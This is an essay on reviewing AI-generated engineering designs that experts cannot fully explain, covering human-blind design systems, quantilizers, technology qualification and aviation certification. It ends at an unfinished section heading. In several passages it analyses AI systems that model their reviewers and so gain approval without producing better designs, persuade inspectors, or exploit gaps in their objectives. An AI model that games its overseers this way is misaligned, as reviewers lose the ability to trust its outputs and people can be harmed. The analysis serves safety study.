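# Reviewing machine-made engineering designs that experts cannot fully understand

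## Design systems that know nothing about people, and what they leave to reviewers

In a design review, reviewers examine a proposed bridge, machine, chip or medicine before anyone builds or sells it. They check the calculations, ask for tests, look for ways the design could hurt someone, and then approve it, reject it or send it back for changes. The practice grew up around human designers, who can usually explain their choices and who know basic facts about people without being told, such as that they have fingers and lungs and often have small children. AI systems now design physical things too. Some of their designs beat the best human work in ways that experts struggle to explain, and some of the systems contain no information about people.

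A *human-blind design system* is an AI system that produces designs from physical or chemical objectives and has no model of human bodies, minds or habits. It takes in quantities such as loads, temperatures and material costs, and returns the design that scores best. A *superhuman design* is one that beats the best human designs on its stated objectives and that experts cannot fully explain. A human-blind system can produce mediocre designs, and superhuman designs can also come from a system that has learned about people from millions of books.

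Gravitational-wave detectors use laser beams kilometres long to register minute distortions of space. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a search for better detectors using an optimisation program called Urania. The researchers gave it a grid of mirrors and beam splitters with up to several hundred adjustable numbers, where different settings produce different instruments. Urania ran a thousand searches in parallel on a physics simulator, raising sensitivity and removing parts that made no difference. After roughly 1.5 million processor-hours, it had found 50 designs that outperformed Voyager, the planned next-generation detector, even though the researchers had first tuned Voyager's parameters for each task. The largest gain in sensitivity over that tuned baseline was a factor of 5.3.

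Rana Adhikari, who had led the optimisation of the existing LIGO detectors, said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the first outputs were "really not comprehensible by people". His team needed months to understand one design, which sends the light around an extra three-kilometre ring and probably exploits a principle that Russian physicists identified decades earlier. The researchers have since explained several designs, but many of the tricks remain "completely alien" to them, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*. Engineers at Princeton have had a similar experience with wireless chips.

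A detector in a closed laboratory endangers few people, but reviewers of a household appliance or a drug need terms for describing harm. A common set comes from *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide that two international standards bodies publish for authors of safety standards. It defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the probability depends on who is exposed, whether the dangerous event happens, and whether anyone can avoid it.

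When the concern is people, it is more useful to define *hazard* slightly more narrowly, as a property of a design that can injure or sicken people under some conditions of making, use or disposal. A *hidden hazard* is one that the reviewers' methods or knowledge do not reveal. The distinction matters because ISO/IEC use "safe" to mean protected only from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. The public takes the word to mean protected from every hazard, which ISO/IEC call a misunderstanding. A product with a hidden hazard can therefore count as safe until somebody falls ill.

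### Why a blind designer is easier to audit

Garrabrant and Kumar (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, gave a reason to think that a design system that knows nothing about people is, in at least one respect, less worrying than one that does. They imagine a very capable AI system whose owners want it to design the mass transit system of a new city. The owners first run it on data from a fake city, then on stranger fake cities to see whether it copes with unfamiliar conditions. The plans look sensible and come with supporting arguments and metrics. The owners must then decide whether to build the real transit system.

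Garrabrant and Kumar answer that it depends on whether the system contains a model of human beings. They distinguish what people want on reflection (here, a good transit system) from how people judge whether they have got it (here, some officials read a plan and approve it). A system that models people can get better at winning approval without designing better transit. A system without such a model can look good to the officials only through its knowledge of transit and luck, so their approval is better evidence that the plan is good. The *mutual information* between the system's output and the judges (how much one reveals about the other) is also lower, which makes the audit more independent. They compare a system that models people to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers instead of the textbook. As the student's score rises, it becomes weaker evidence that the student knows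 the subject.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let half of all candidate designs be good, and let 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones look good to reviewers. Among designs that look good, the share that really are good is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 89%.

If the designer has an accurate model of the reviewers, and 70% of its bad designs therefore look good to them, the share of good designs among those that look good falls to 53%. This is hardly better than the 50% before review.

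The independence is imperfect because, if the owners reject flawed plans and adjust the system until one passes, the process drifts towards plans that fool them. Garrabrant and Kumar consider this pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its judges. A second benefit, in their view, is that programming errors in a system without knowledge of people are more likely to produce something useless, whereas the same errors in a system with that knowledge can produce behaviour that exploits human weaknesses, such as manipulation.

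### What blindness leaves out

The argument so far concerns deception and applies much less to injury, as the same arithmetic shows. Suppose reviewers cannot see a hazard, so hazardous and harmless designs each look good 80% of the time. The share of harmless designs among those that pass is then 50%, the same as before the review, even if the designer isn't trying to deceive anyone. A system that has no reason to deceive its reviewers also has no reason to avoid harming people, so every requirement that concerns people has to come from the specification or the review.

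An optimiser can also exploit what the specification omits, as Urania shows in a harmless case. Krenn and colleagues scored each detector at 100 frequencies because using fewer often led to pathological solutions, and they added penalties to rule out designs with unreasonably large optical power. A person had to think of each limit. These limits kept the instrument buildable, but none addressed eye safety for the technician who would align the mirrors.

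A heat-recovery ventilator replaces stale indoor air with fresh outdoor air, passing the two streams along opposite sides of thin walls so that heat crosses over but air does not. In an invented example, a system that knows nothing about people designs the inner channels of a household model to transfer as much heat as possible while using little fan power and little material. The result is a tangle of branching, twisting passages that beats the best conventional core on all three objectives. Heat-transfer engineers can explain parts of the design but not all of it.

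In a humid summer, in a house with air conditioning, moist air from outside cools against this ventilator's inner walls and leaves water in pockets on the fresh-air side. If mould grows there, the fan blows spores into the bedrooms. None of the three objectives penalises such a pocket. Condensing vapour gives up heat to the wall, so a damp channel might even score better than a dry one.

The first steps of the ISO/IEC procedure for reducing risk depend on facts about people. Someone must identify the likely users, including those at greater risk because of age, illness or disability. The next step is to identify the intended use and the "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use the supplier did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. The search for hazards begins only after these steps, and it runs from installation through maintenance and repair to disposal.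 For the ventilator, this means knowing that some owners never change a filter, and that somebody bothered by a draught will tape over the inlet. A human-blind system cannot predict either behaviour, though both are obvious to any caretaker.

ISO/IEC rank changing the design to remove a hazard above adding guards, and guards above warning the user, because guards fail and people ignore instructions. The best remedy therefore belongs to the design stage, when a system that knows nothing about people was working alone. A reviewer who later finds the damp pocket, in a shape that nobody fully understands, cannot fill it in and trust that the rest still works. Running the optimiser again with a new constraint would produce a new design that needs its own review. A label telling the owner to dry the core every month costs much less, but is a much worse remedy.

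### Objections, and the systems that exist

One difficulty Garrabrant and Kumar list with their own proposal is that no useful task is entirely free of people. A transit system exists to carry passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains some trace of whoever composed it. The ventilator's specification would give an airflow that suits human breathing and a casing that fits a human house. This is a fair objection to any claim of perfect blindness, but it seems minor for engineering tasks. An airflow figure reveals little about how to talk an inspector into a bad design. It also reveals little about mould and lungs, so it does not supply the care for people that the design system lacks.

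The loss of usefulness is a more serious drawback. People are bad at writing down everything they want, which is why much AI research has moved towards systems that infer it from human behaviour and feedback. A system without a model of people needs a complete specification and cannot fill in what its writers forget. Garrabrant and Kumar acknowledge this, and also that modelling people may be the best route to good performance on many tasks. They do not present their case as decisive. They advise deciding early whether to model people, and then doing it either very well or not at all.

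Industry has mostly adopted design systems that do know about people. The leading engineering agents of 2026 run on language models, which learn a great deal about people from the text that people wrote. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that a balloon expands inside a blood vessel. The model could set about 1,650 values of the stent's geometry and run up to 15 simulations. It cut the strain in the stent's bends by 32%. Tosca, an industrial program that uses computed stresses to shift a part's surface in small steps, cut the strain by about a tenth within the same limit and then stopped improving. Chip design shows the same trend. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had optimised circuits in the company's Jalapeño chip, and Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts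 Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, described seven specialised agents from Synopsys.

Tosca and Urania come much closer to being human-blind than GPT-6 Astra does, so the stent result looks like a rough measure of how much performance a system loses by being human-blind. It is rough because Tosca is built to refine shapes and cannot rework their proportions, and because Starostina and colleagues found that a conventional optimiser was competitive on a smaller problem with only four adjustable values. The language model presumably benefited from its knowledge of mechanics, not its knowledge of people, but both come from the same training text, and nobody has a reliable way to keep one and discard the other.

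Many systems combine language models with narrow optimisers. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that directs two such optimisers, one that removes material where stress is low and another that adjusts dimensions. The system's floating foundation for a 20-megawatt wind turbine uses 8.1% less steel than one that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years. The system grades candidate designs on capacity, steel, cost, ease of construction and fatigue life. Separate checks of strength and stability protect workers indirectly, but no grade concerns the people who will weld or climb the structure.

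A language model may well have learned that technicians climb turbines, and a reviewer can ask it about hazards, which nobody can do with Tosca. But the audit is less independent, because the stent agent submitted its reasons with every design, and a model trained on human writing has learned what a convincing reason looks like. Reviewers of such a system have to worry about being persuaded, in addition to everything they would have to check in a design from a system that knows nothing about people. Systems that know nothing about people are worth studying separately because reviewers' other problems are easier to see when persuasion isn't one of them.

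### The burden in numbers

How much then rests on the review depends on three quantities. Let N be the number of designs submitted, h the share of them that is hazardous, and c the *catch rate*, the share of hazardous designs that the review finds before approval. Then

harmful designs released = N × h × (1 − c).

If manufacturers submit 1,000 designs and 2% are hazardous, a review that catches 90% of the hazardous designs releases 2 of the 20, and one that catches 30% releases 14. The formula counts designs rather than injuries, and a single ventilator core design with a damp pocket may end up in a hundred thousand homes or in none.

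Hazards that the reviewers' methods cannot reveal limit the catch rate, c. If half of the 20 hazardous designs have only hazards of this kind, reviewers who catch all the others will still have a catch rate of 50% and release 10 hazardous designs. More hours of the same checks will not reduce the number released. For that, reviewers need a different method or new knowledge.

N, the number of submissions, also rises when designs are easier to produce. If there are 10,000 submissions and 2% are still harmful, reviewers who catch 90% of the harmful designs will release 20. To get back to 2, they would have to catch 99% while reviewing ten times as many designs.

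In practice nobody knows h or c. Reviewers can count only the designs they stopped, which is N × h × c. Stopping 18 designs out of 1,000 is consistent with a hazardous share of 2% and a catch rate of 90%, which leaves 2 harmful designs on sale. It is equally consistent with a share of 6% and a catch rate of 30%, which leaves 42 on sale.

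## Limiting the system to designs people can inspect

A manufacturer can influence how many hazardous designs slip through review, even though nobody can count them, by choosing the *design space* before any design exists. The design space is the set of all designs that the system may propose. A narrow space excludes shapes that nobody has experience with, so reviewers' existing checks still suit the designs they receive. It can also exclude designs that are better than human ones, which the system was meant to find.

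### Ways to narrow the space

The strictest of the usual limits is a *template*, a finished layout with a few dimensions left open. For the household ventilator, it might be a stack of flat plates with straight channels between them, all sloping towards a drain. The system sets five numbers, such as the thickness and spacing of the plates. Reviewers study the layout once, then check only that the numbers stay within agreed ranges. They can build all 32 (2⁵) combinations of minimum and maximum values and look for standing water. These tests miss hazards that are worst at intermediate values, such as a plate that vibrates loose only at a certain thickness within the range.

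A *catalogue* limits which parts the system can use but not how it arranges them. Each part has a history of use, but 50 parts can fill ten positions in about 10¹⁷ ways. A manufacturer could test all 1,225 pairs of different parts for corrosion where two metals touch, but there are 19,600 sets of three. Urania's detectors consisted of mirrors and beam splitters familiar to anyone who works in optics, but physicists still struggled to understand the designs.

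A *design grammar* is a set of rules for building a shape step by step. One rule might let a channel split in two, and another might let it turn as long as it keeps sloping downwards. Reviewers can use these rules to prove things about designs they have never seen. If the starting shape drains and every rule preserves drainage, then every design the rules can produce will drain, however strange it looks. Such a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to check, in this case drainage.

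A cruder approach is to limit the geometry directly. A minimum channel width of 8 millimetres would let a cleaning brush and an inspection camera reach every surface. If the core has to consist of eight identical wedges, reviewers have only one wedge shape to inspect, and the optimiser has 200 free values instead of 1,600. However, the wedges still behave differently, because gravity makes water gather in the lowest one.

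Engineers can also divide a product into *modules* that meet only at specified connections, so that a laboratory can test each one alone. A ventilator with five modules in ten versions each has 100,000 possible assemblies but only 50 modules to test. *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists modularity among the established principles of systems engineering, but also notes that real subsystems are strongly coupled. Engineers can therefore rely on the smaller number of tests only if they have a complete list of what crosses each connection. For example, a list of air, heat and electric current would omit vibration and mould spores.

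### Grading what is new

A manufacturer may prefer to allow some unfamiliar items and examine them more closely. The offshore oil industry does this with *technology qualification*, a procedure for equipment that existing standards do not cover. A common reference is DNV-RP-A203, from the Norwegian certification company DNV (formerly DNVGL). In the current edition, DNV (2019) aims to make the list of failure modes, and the tests for them, relevant and complete.

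The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Recommended practice for Qualification of new technology and barrier elements* (2022) lists the steps in order. Engineers describe the technology, its intended use and the targets it must meet. They grade its novelty so that they can focus on the areas of greatest uncertainty. Then they identify how it could fail, plan tests and analyses for those risks, carry them out, and judge whether the evidence shows that the technology meets the targets.

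The grade depends on how proven the technology is and how familiar the application is. CCS Norway's *Developing Longship key lessons learned* explains that only Category 1, a proven technology in a known application, needs no qualification. A flat-plate ventilator core in an ordinary house would probably be in Category 1. The same core in a hospital ward would need qualification, as would the tangled core that nobody fully understands, wherever it was used. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, likewise treats a known product used in a new way as new technology.

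Longship, a Norwegian project to capture carbon dioxide from industrial exhaust, shows the purpose of the second half of the grade. The capture plants use amines, solvents that can break down into nitrosamines and nitramines, which may be carcinogenic. The cement maker Heidelberg Materials chose an amine technology that had already passed qualification for another Norwegian project, but still required a pilot test on the exhaust of its own cement plant, which ran for about 7,400 operating hours. Fortum Oslo Varme, which burns waste, chose a technology already in use at a Canadian power station. It also built a pilot plant, because the power station's exhaust had a different composition and its emission limits were looser.

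In Longship, the grade directed effort to the right place but did not reveal the carcinogens. People knew to measure them because planners of an earlier project had recognised the danger and a research programme had begun to study it in 2008. Reviewers of a superhuman design may have no earlier project to learn from.

Some versions of the procedure also cover familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations. DNVGL's *Technology Qualification* (2013) warns that a system may need qualification as a whole if proven components are assembled differently. Bureau Veritas' *Risk Based Qualification of New Technology* (2020) includes unproven integration of equipment in its scope. *The Habitable Worlds Observatory Technology Development Plan* (2026), written for a planned NASA space telescope, goes further and classes a technology as new if its application exceeds demonstrated performance. Under that rule,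 almost every superhuman design counts as new, even one made entirely of catalogue parts, because by definition it outperforms the best human designs.

### Drawing from a trusted distribution

Templates and grades are rules of thumb. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, a method with a mathematical guarantee. It starts from a *base distribution*, a collection of designs that people trust, each with a probability. It ranks these designs by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, with chances proportional to the original probabilities.

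An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why picking at random can be better than picking the top scorer. There are three options, with base probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the scoring formula includes a spurious component and gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. A maximiser always picks the third option, which is the rarest and the worst. A quantilizer on the same numbers gives these averages:

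| Fraction kept (q) | Average score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.624 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0.640 | 0.40 |

The score rises all the way down the table, but acceptability rises at first and then collapses. Someone who watched only the score would miss the collapse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that quantilizers in general have this problem, because tightening the selection seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

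In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result for AI agents that act in complex environments. Under the conditions they assume, an agent that optimises an imperfect objective without limit causes a catastrophe, while one that stays close enough to a harmless starting behaviour can improve on that behaviour. The proof does not give engineers a way to work out how close is close enough.

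### The bound, and what it depends on

The guarantee follows from one observation. Let γ(d) be the probability of design d in the base distribution, and let H(d) be the harm it would do, which is never negative. The designs that the quantilizer keeps had a total probability of q and now need a total of 1, so each becomes 1/q times as likely as before. Discarded designs drop to zero, and a design on the borderline ends up somewhere between. For every design, then, the quantilizer's probability Q(d) satisfies

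Q(d) ≤ γ(d) / q.

Multiplying by the harm and adding up over all designs gives

expected harm = Σ Q(d) H(d) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(d) H(d),

and the last sum is the expected harm of the base distribution. If an average design from that distribution causes 0.01 illnesses a year, one picked with q = 0.1 causes at most 0.1 on average, and one picked with q = 0.001 causes at most 10.

The same limit applies to the share of hazardous designs. If 2% of the base distribution is hazardous, at most 20% of the designs picked with q = 0.1 are hazardous. With q = 0.001, the limit is 2,000%, so it offers no protection. There are twenty times as many hazardous designs as places in the top slice, and they could fill it. To guarantee that at most 2% of the picked designs are hazardous at that setting, the base distribution could contain no more than one hazardous design in 50,000.

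These are worst cases, which arise when hazardous designs score best, as ventilator designs with damp channels might. If hazards are unrelated to the score, quantilizing leaves the share of hazardous designs at 2%.

This approach depends on a trusted base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* does not settle where one would come from. For a system that knows nothing about people, the obvious source is the work of human engineers. They avoid shapes that hold water even when no written objective mentions mould, and a system that draws from their designs inherits the habit without representing it. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the general condition that demonstrations must contain whatever the teacher leaves out of the instructions. A collection of random shapes fails this condition everywhere, and even a collection of ventilators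 that work well in Norway may fail it in Singapore.

Carey also shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how much unscored good a design can do. Without one, large hidden benefits in some base designs could mask large hidden harms in others, and the selection might keep only the harmful ones. Counting only harm, as above, avoids this problem. There is no guarantee for a design with zero probability in the base distribution.

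Repetition also weakens the guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a similar problem arises when a manufacturer keeps drawing designs. A simple method related to the quantilizer draws N designs and keeps the one with the best score, which makes any design at most N times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw. Ten draws therefore have the same limit as q = 0.1. If the manufacturer dislikes the result and draws 10,000 more, the limit rises about a thousandfold. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) observes that this method depends critically on the quality of the scoring model.

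Experimental support for quantilizers is mixed. Carey compared them with pure optimisers and pure imitators on three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score. In one, a one-legged robot had to travel forward without falling, but its score measured how far it leaned. The optimiser leaned forward and fell over. A quantilizer trained on the top 1% of human demonstrations did clearly better than the imitator, which learned from all of them. Quantilizers beat the optimiser on all three tasks but did somewhat worse than the imitators on the other two, including a pinball game, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

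### What restriction costs

If scores in the base distribution follow a bell curve, a more cautious quantilizer gives up only a modest amount of performance. The average score in the top tenth is 1.75 standard deviations above the overall average, and in the top thousandth it is 3.37 above. Suppose human-designed ventilators recover 80% of the heat on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then average about 85%, and one with q = 0.001 would average about 90% but permit a hundred times as much harm.

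We can learn little from the bell curve about superhuman designs, which people would almost never have drawn. Few published comparisons give one system the same task with and without a template, so the loss from using a template has to be estimated from less direct evidence. Krenn and colleagues' detectors provide nearly that comparison, because the 5.3-fold gain was over a human layout with tuned parameters, which is what a template allows. The stent experiment also suggests a loss, since the language model could rework the proportions and Tosca could not, but the gap between their results also reflects other differences between the two systems. When the problem had only four adjustable values, a conventional optimiser did about as well.

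In *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025), chip designers at Princeton similarly report that starting from fixed geometric templates limits the designs engineers can reach, and that free-form designs can avoid many of the trade-offs of known layouts. The researchers built and measured free-form chips.

The loss from this limit seems small for simple products with a handful of dimensions, and large where the arrangement is also open. Whether to accept it depends on the product. A few percentage points of heat recovery are a poor reason to put an unfamiliar shape into a hundred thousand bedrooms, but a much better stent could save lives that would be lost if the system had to follow a template. Gassnova, the Norwegian state company behind the Longship carbon capture project, encouraged proven technology unless the benefit of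 something new significantly outweighed the risk. In the end, only the amine capture technology had no proven fallback.

### Familiar hazards and rival manufacturers

Ordinary-looking designs can also kill people, as happened in 1981 when walkways hung from conventional steel rods fell in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. No restriction makes a design safer than the tradition it comes from. This limit is explicit in the quantilizer's bound, which is a multiple of the harm that the base distribution already does. Novelty grading could even increase the danger if reviewers assume that Category 1 designs need no further checking.

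Familiar designs can still be hazardous, but limiting the system to them should help reviewers catch more of the hazardous ones. Reviewers know how flat-plate ventilators fail, for example. If restricting designs to a template raised the share of hazardous designs that reviewers catch from 30% to 90%, a manufacturer that submitted 20 hazardous designs would release 2 of them instead of 14. Nobody has measured the real improvement, and it would be smaller if the system could combine parts from a catalogue, because known parts can interact in ways that no reviewer has seen.

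Competition is a harder objection to answer. A manufacturer that keeps to a template may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the customers cannot see the difference in risk. In regulated industries, certification requirements partly offset this pressure. Lee and colleagues note that aviation regulators require an auditable chain of evidence, so designs close to existing ones may be easier to certify. They regard this as a drawback because it discourages radical designs by AI, but it also means that firms in these industries give up less by accepting a limit.

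Elsewhere the limit would have to apply to every seller, and some limits are much easier to enforce than others. An inspector can check a template or a minimum channel width by measuring the product, but can't determine the value of q from the finished design. To verify q, the inspector would need access to the system that made the design, the collection it drew from, and a record of how many times the manufacturer drew.

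## Approving a design because its workings are understood

If a manufacturer accepts none of these limits and submits the tangled ventilator core, the reviewers will probably start by asking how it works. *Mechanism evidence* is grounds for approval based on understanding how a design works. The alternative, *behavioural evidence*, is based on what a design did in tests or in use.

### What counts as mechanism evidence

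Mechanism evidence starts with a complete causal chain. In a structure, engineers call this chain the *load path*, the route a force takes through each beam and bolt to the ground. In a flat-plate ventilator, a reviewer can trace how vapour condenses on a plate and how the water then runs down the slope into a tray and leaves through a drain.

The reviewer also needs calculations that a second engineer can repeat. If 180 kilograms of air pass through the core each hour and each kilogram leaves 2 grams of water behind, the tray receives 360 grams an hour. A drain that carries 1,000 grams an hour has nearly three times the necessary capacity. Another engineer can check this in a few minutes and point out any number that looks wrong.

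Finally, the reviewer needs a list of *failure modes*, the ways each part can stop working. For example, dust may clog the drain, and the reviewer can use the causal chain to work out that a two-litre tray would then overflow after about five and a half hours. Engineers could still simulate the airflow through the tangled core, but nobody could say which of its passages act as drains.

American rules for large aircraft show how far certification depends on such knowledge. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires manufacturers to prove a structure's strength by testing, unless experience has shown that analysis is reliable for structures of that kind. According to the FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), the intent of this rule has not changed since the early 1940s. The FAA accepts standard formulas as reliable where load paths are well defined, but it accepts computer models of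 complex structures only after full-scale tests have confirmed them.

A structure that closely resembles a tested one may need no new test. One with significantly different geometry or load paths normally needs tests up to its *ultimate load*, usually 1.5 times the highest load expected in service. A bracket that an optimiser has turned into a dense network of struts would presumably belong in the second group.

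Engineers need to understand a design even when they test it. If a part breaks below its ultimate load, the FAA expects the manufacturer to find out why, and the amount of further testing depends on how well engineers understand the failure. A manufacturer may rely on tests alone, but if a flight load has only one path through the structure, the manufacturer then has to increase the test load to allow for weak batches of material, typically by 15% for metals.

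### How aircraft engineers calculate a one-in-a-billion risk

A separate rule, 14 CFR 25.1309, covers most of an aircraft's equipment, such as its electronics and hydraulics. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how manufacturers can comply. They list the *failure conditions*, meaning the ways in which failures could affect the aircraft or people, and grade each one by severity. The worse the effect, the rarer it must be:

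| Grade | Effect on people other than the crew | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

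The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, so they allowed one accident caused by systems per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ for each. This method works only if engineers can identify every condition. A design could meet the limit for each condition they list and still exceed the total allowance because of conditions nobody thought of.

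No manufacturer can fly a prototype for a billion hours, so engineers build the probability up from components. In a *fault tree*, they start with an unwanted event and work down to the combinations of component failures that would cause it. The FAA gives an example with seven combinations and a flight of 2.5 hours. In one of them, an active part fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Its partner fails at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, but that failure can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours. The probability that both have failed is

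(10⁻⁷ × 2.5) × (4 × 10⁻⁶ × 1,000) = 10⁻⁹ per flight.

The probabilities of all seven combinations add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is just within the limit. The design still does not comply, because at any time there is a 0.4% chance that the second part has already broken without anyone knowing, and the rule allows only 0.1% when one further failure would be catastrophic.

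Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If two parts each fail independently once in 100,000 flights, they should fail together once in 10 billion. But if one in a thousand failures of the first part also disables the second, perhaps by leaking fluid onto it, they fail together about once in 100 million flights, a hundred times as often. Engineers therefore study which parts are close together, what a fire or a bird strike would do to several at once, and which design errors they might share.

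Showing that failures are independent is probably the hardest requirement for a superhuman design to meet. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless they are shown to be independent. If experts cannot explain how a design's parts affect one another, they cannot show this, and the FAA would not count its backup parts as protection. The FAA then could not approve the design if its failure would be catastrophic, whatever probability of failure the manufacturer had calculated.

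The rule allows complex systems. The FAA calls a system complex if people need analytical methods to understand how it works or fails, but notes that such a system may still fail in simple ways. Its example is an instrument that predicts wind shear, a sudden change in wind. The software may be intricate, but the instrument can fail only by giving a false alert, giving misleading information or no longer predicting. A reviewer can judge these failures without understanding the code.

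This shortcut works for an instrument whose only important output is information. A ventilator, however, can deliver the right amount of air at the right temperature and still make people ill. The FAA asks manufacturers to look separately for such dangers, such as equipment that releases toxic gas or overheats while still performing its function. Manufacturers have to know what is inside the equipment to do this.

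Relying on evidence of how a design works has also left risks unaddressed, even when engineers understood the design well. The criteria in 25.1309 dated from 1970. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), until September 2024 the regulations did not prevent the certification of an aircraft in which an unnoticed failure could combine with one other to cause a catastrophe. Engineers could trace how these failures would combine, but the rule did not require them to limit this particular risk. Weak standards for such failures had contributed to accidents and incidents.

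When a design has novel features that existing rules do not cover, the FAA writes *special conditions* for that design. In June 2026, it proposed updating its standards for large aircraft so that fewer projects would need special conditions, and said this would maintain or improve safety. This seems sensible for technology that has become routine, but a superhuman design is a better candidate for individual rules because its weaknesses may not resemble those of earlier designs.

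### Designs that worked before anyone could explain them

In December 2024, engineers led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton published designs for wireless chips whose metal patterns an AI system had created. They had the chips made, and the chips worked. Sengupta said that people cannot really understand the shapes. The equations of electromagnetism are well known, so anyone with the right software can repeat the calculations of how a pattern will behave. An engineer can therefore confirm that a pattern works without being able to explain how it works, what each piece of metal is for, or which other signals it might disturb.

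People can recover an explanation by simplifying a design, as Krenn and colleagues did with the gravitational-wave detectors. First, a program set each mirror to its most transparent or most reflective state and kept the change if sensitivity hardly changed. This removed most of the lasers. The researchers then shortened long light paths, replaced groups of mirrors with single mirrors that had the same effect, and optimised what was left.

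The researchers could then test their ideas about how the simplified designs worked. In a detector for supernovae, they suspected that light was pushing on two 10-gram mirrors and amplifying the signal. They reran the simulation with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light cannot move, and found that the effect made the signal about a thousand times stronger. They recognised it as a new version of the *optical spring*, a technique physicists had already applied to conventional detectors.

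Explaining the designs took a lot of work. The paper explains three of the 50 in detail, and one design had occupied Adhikari's team for months. If each took three months, a single team would need more than 12 years for all 50. One of the three designs also lost half its sensitivity when it was simplified.

The work also revealed that the search had scored the designs without counting the noise from mirror coatings, which vibrate because of heat. When the researchers calculated this noise for the simplified versions, it was unacceptably high in those with very short light paths. Because they understood the design, they knew which mirrors were responsible and that a longer path would help by spreading the beam over more of the mirror. They raised the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised again. Like the damp pocket in the ventilator, the noise was a property that the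 objective ignored, though it endangered measurements rather than people.

However, the explanations apply to the simplified detectors, not the ones Urania originally produced. A ventilator manufacturer could simplify its core the same way by blocking one passage at a time and leaving it blocked if heat recovery barely changed. Reviewers might then understand the simplified core, but the manufacturer would have to sell that version, because a passage that contributes nothing to heat recovery can still hold water.

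Adrian Thompson's 1996 experiment at the University of Sussex is a warning that a causal chain can look complete when it isn't. Thompson used simulated evolution to configure part of a programmable chip to distinguish a low tone from a high one. The program tried each candidate on the real chip and bred new ones from the best. Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to find out which ones the successful circuit needed. The circuit worked less well when he fixed certain cells that had no visible connection to the output. These cells apparently influenced the others through physical effects that the wiring diagram left out. The circuit also worked less well when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

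An expert who studied only the diagram would have called those cells irrelevant. This matters for aircraft certification, because the FAA lets manufacturers disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it could not happen. Such judgements rest on experience with human designs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26 cases of AI systems that surprised their developers, including physics experiments that people first dismissed as impossible and later confirmed. Experts who misjudge what an unfamiliar design can do can also misjudge how it can fail.

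### Which kind of understanding finds hazards

People may understand why a design works, what would break it, or what else it does, but knowing one does not guarantee knowing the others. The tangled core, for example, might work because its branches keep mixing the air. Dust in a narrow branch might break it, and it could also hold water and hum at night.

When engineers say they understand a design, they usually mean they know why it works, but that part of understanding is the least useful for finding hazards. The wind-shear instrument shows that reviewers can sometimes do without it. It helps when the hazard is part of what makes the design perform. For example, if the core owes some of its efficiency to damp channels, an engineer who worked out why it is so efficient would also discover the water. The same engineer could easily miss the hum, because it contributes nothing to efficiency.

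Knowing what would break a design matters most when people depend on it to keep working, as they do with a stent or an aircraft's controls. Engineers record this knowledge in fault trees. Thompson's experiment shows that they can gain some of it without an explanation of how the design works, by disabling parts one at a time. But they cannot disable every combination of parts, so they need some theory about which combinations matter.

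Searching for hazards depends most on knowing a design's effects beyond its main function, because a product can injure people even when every part works as intended. Reviewers cannot learn about these effects from an explanation of heat transfer. Someone has to trace how water, noise and dust reach people, and know how each affects them.

### The dispute over insisting on explanations

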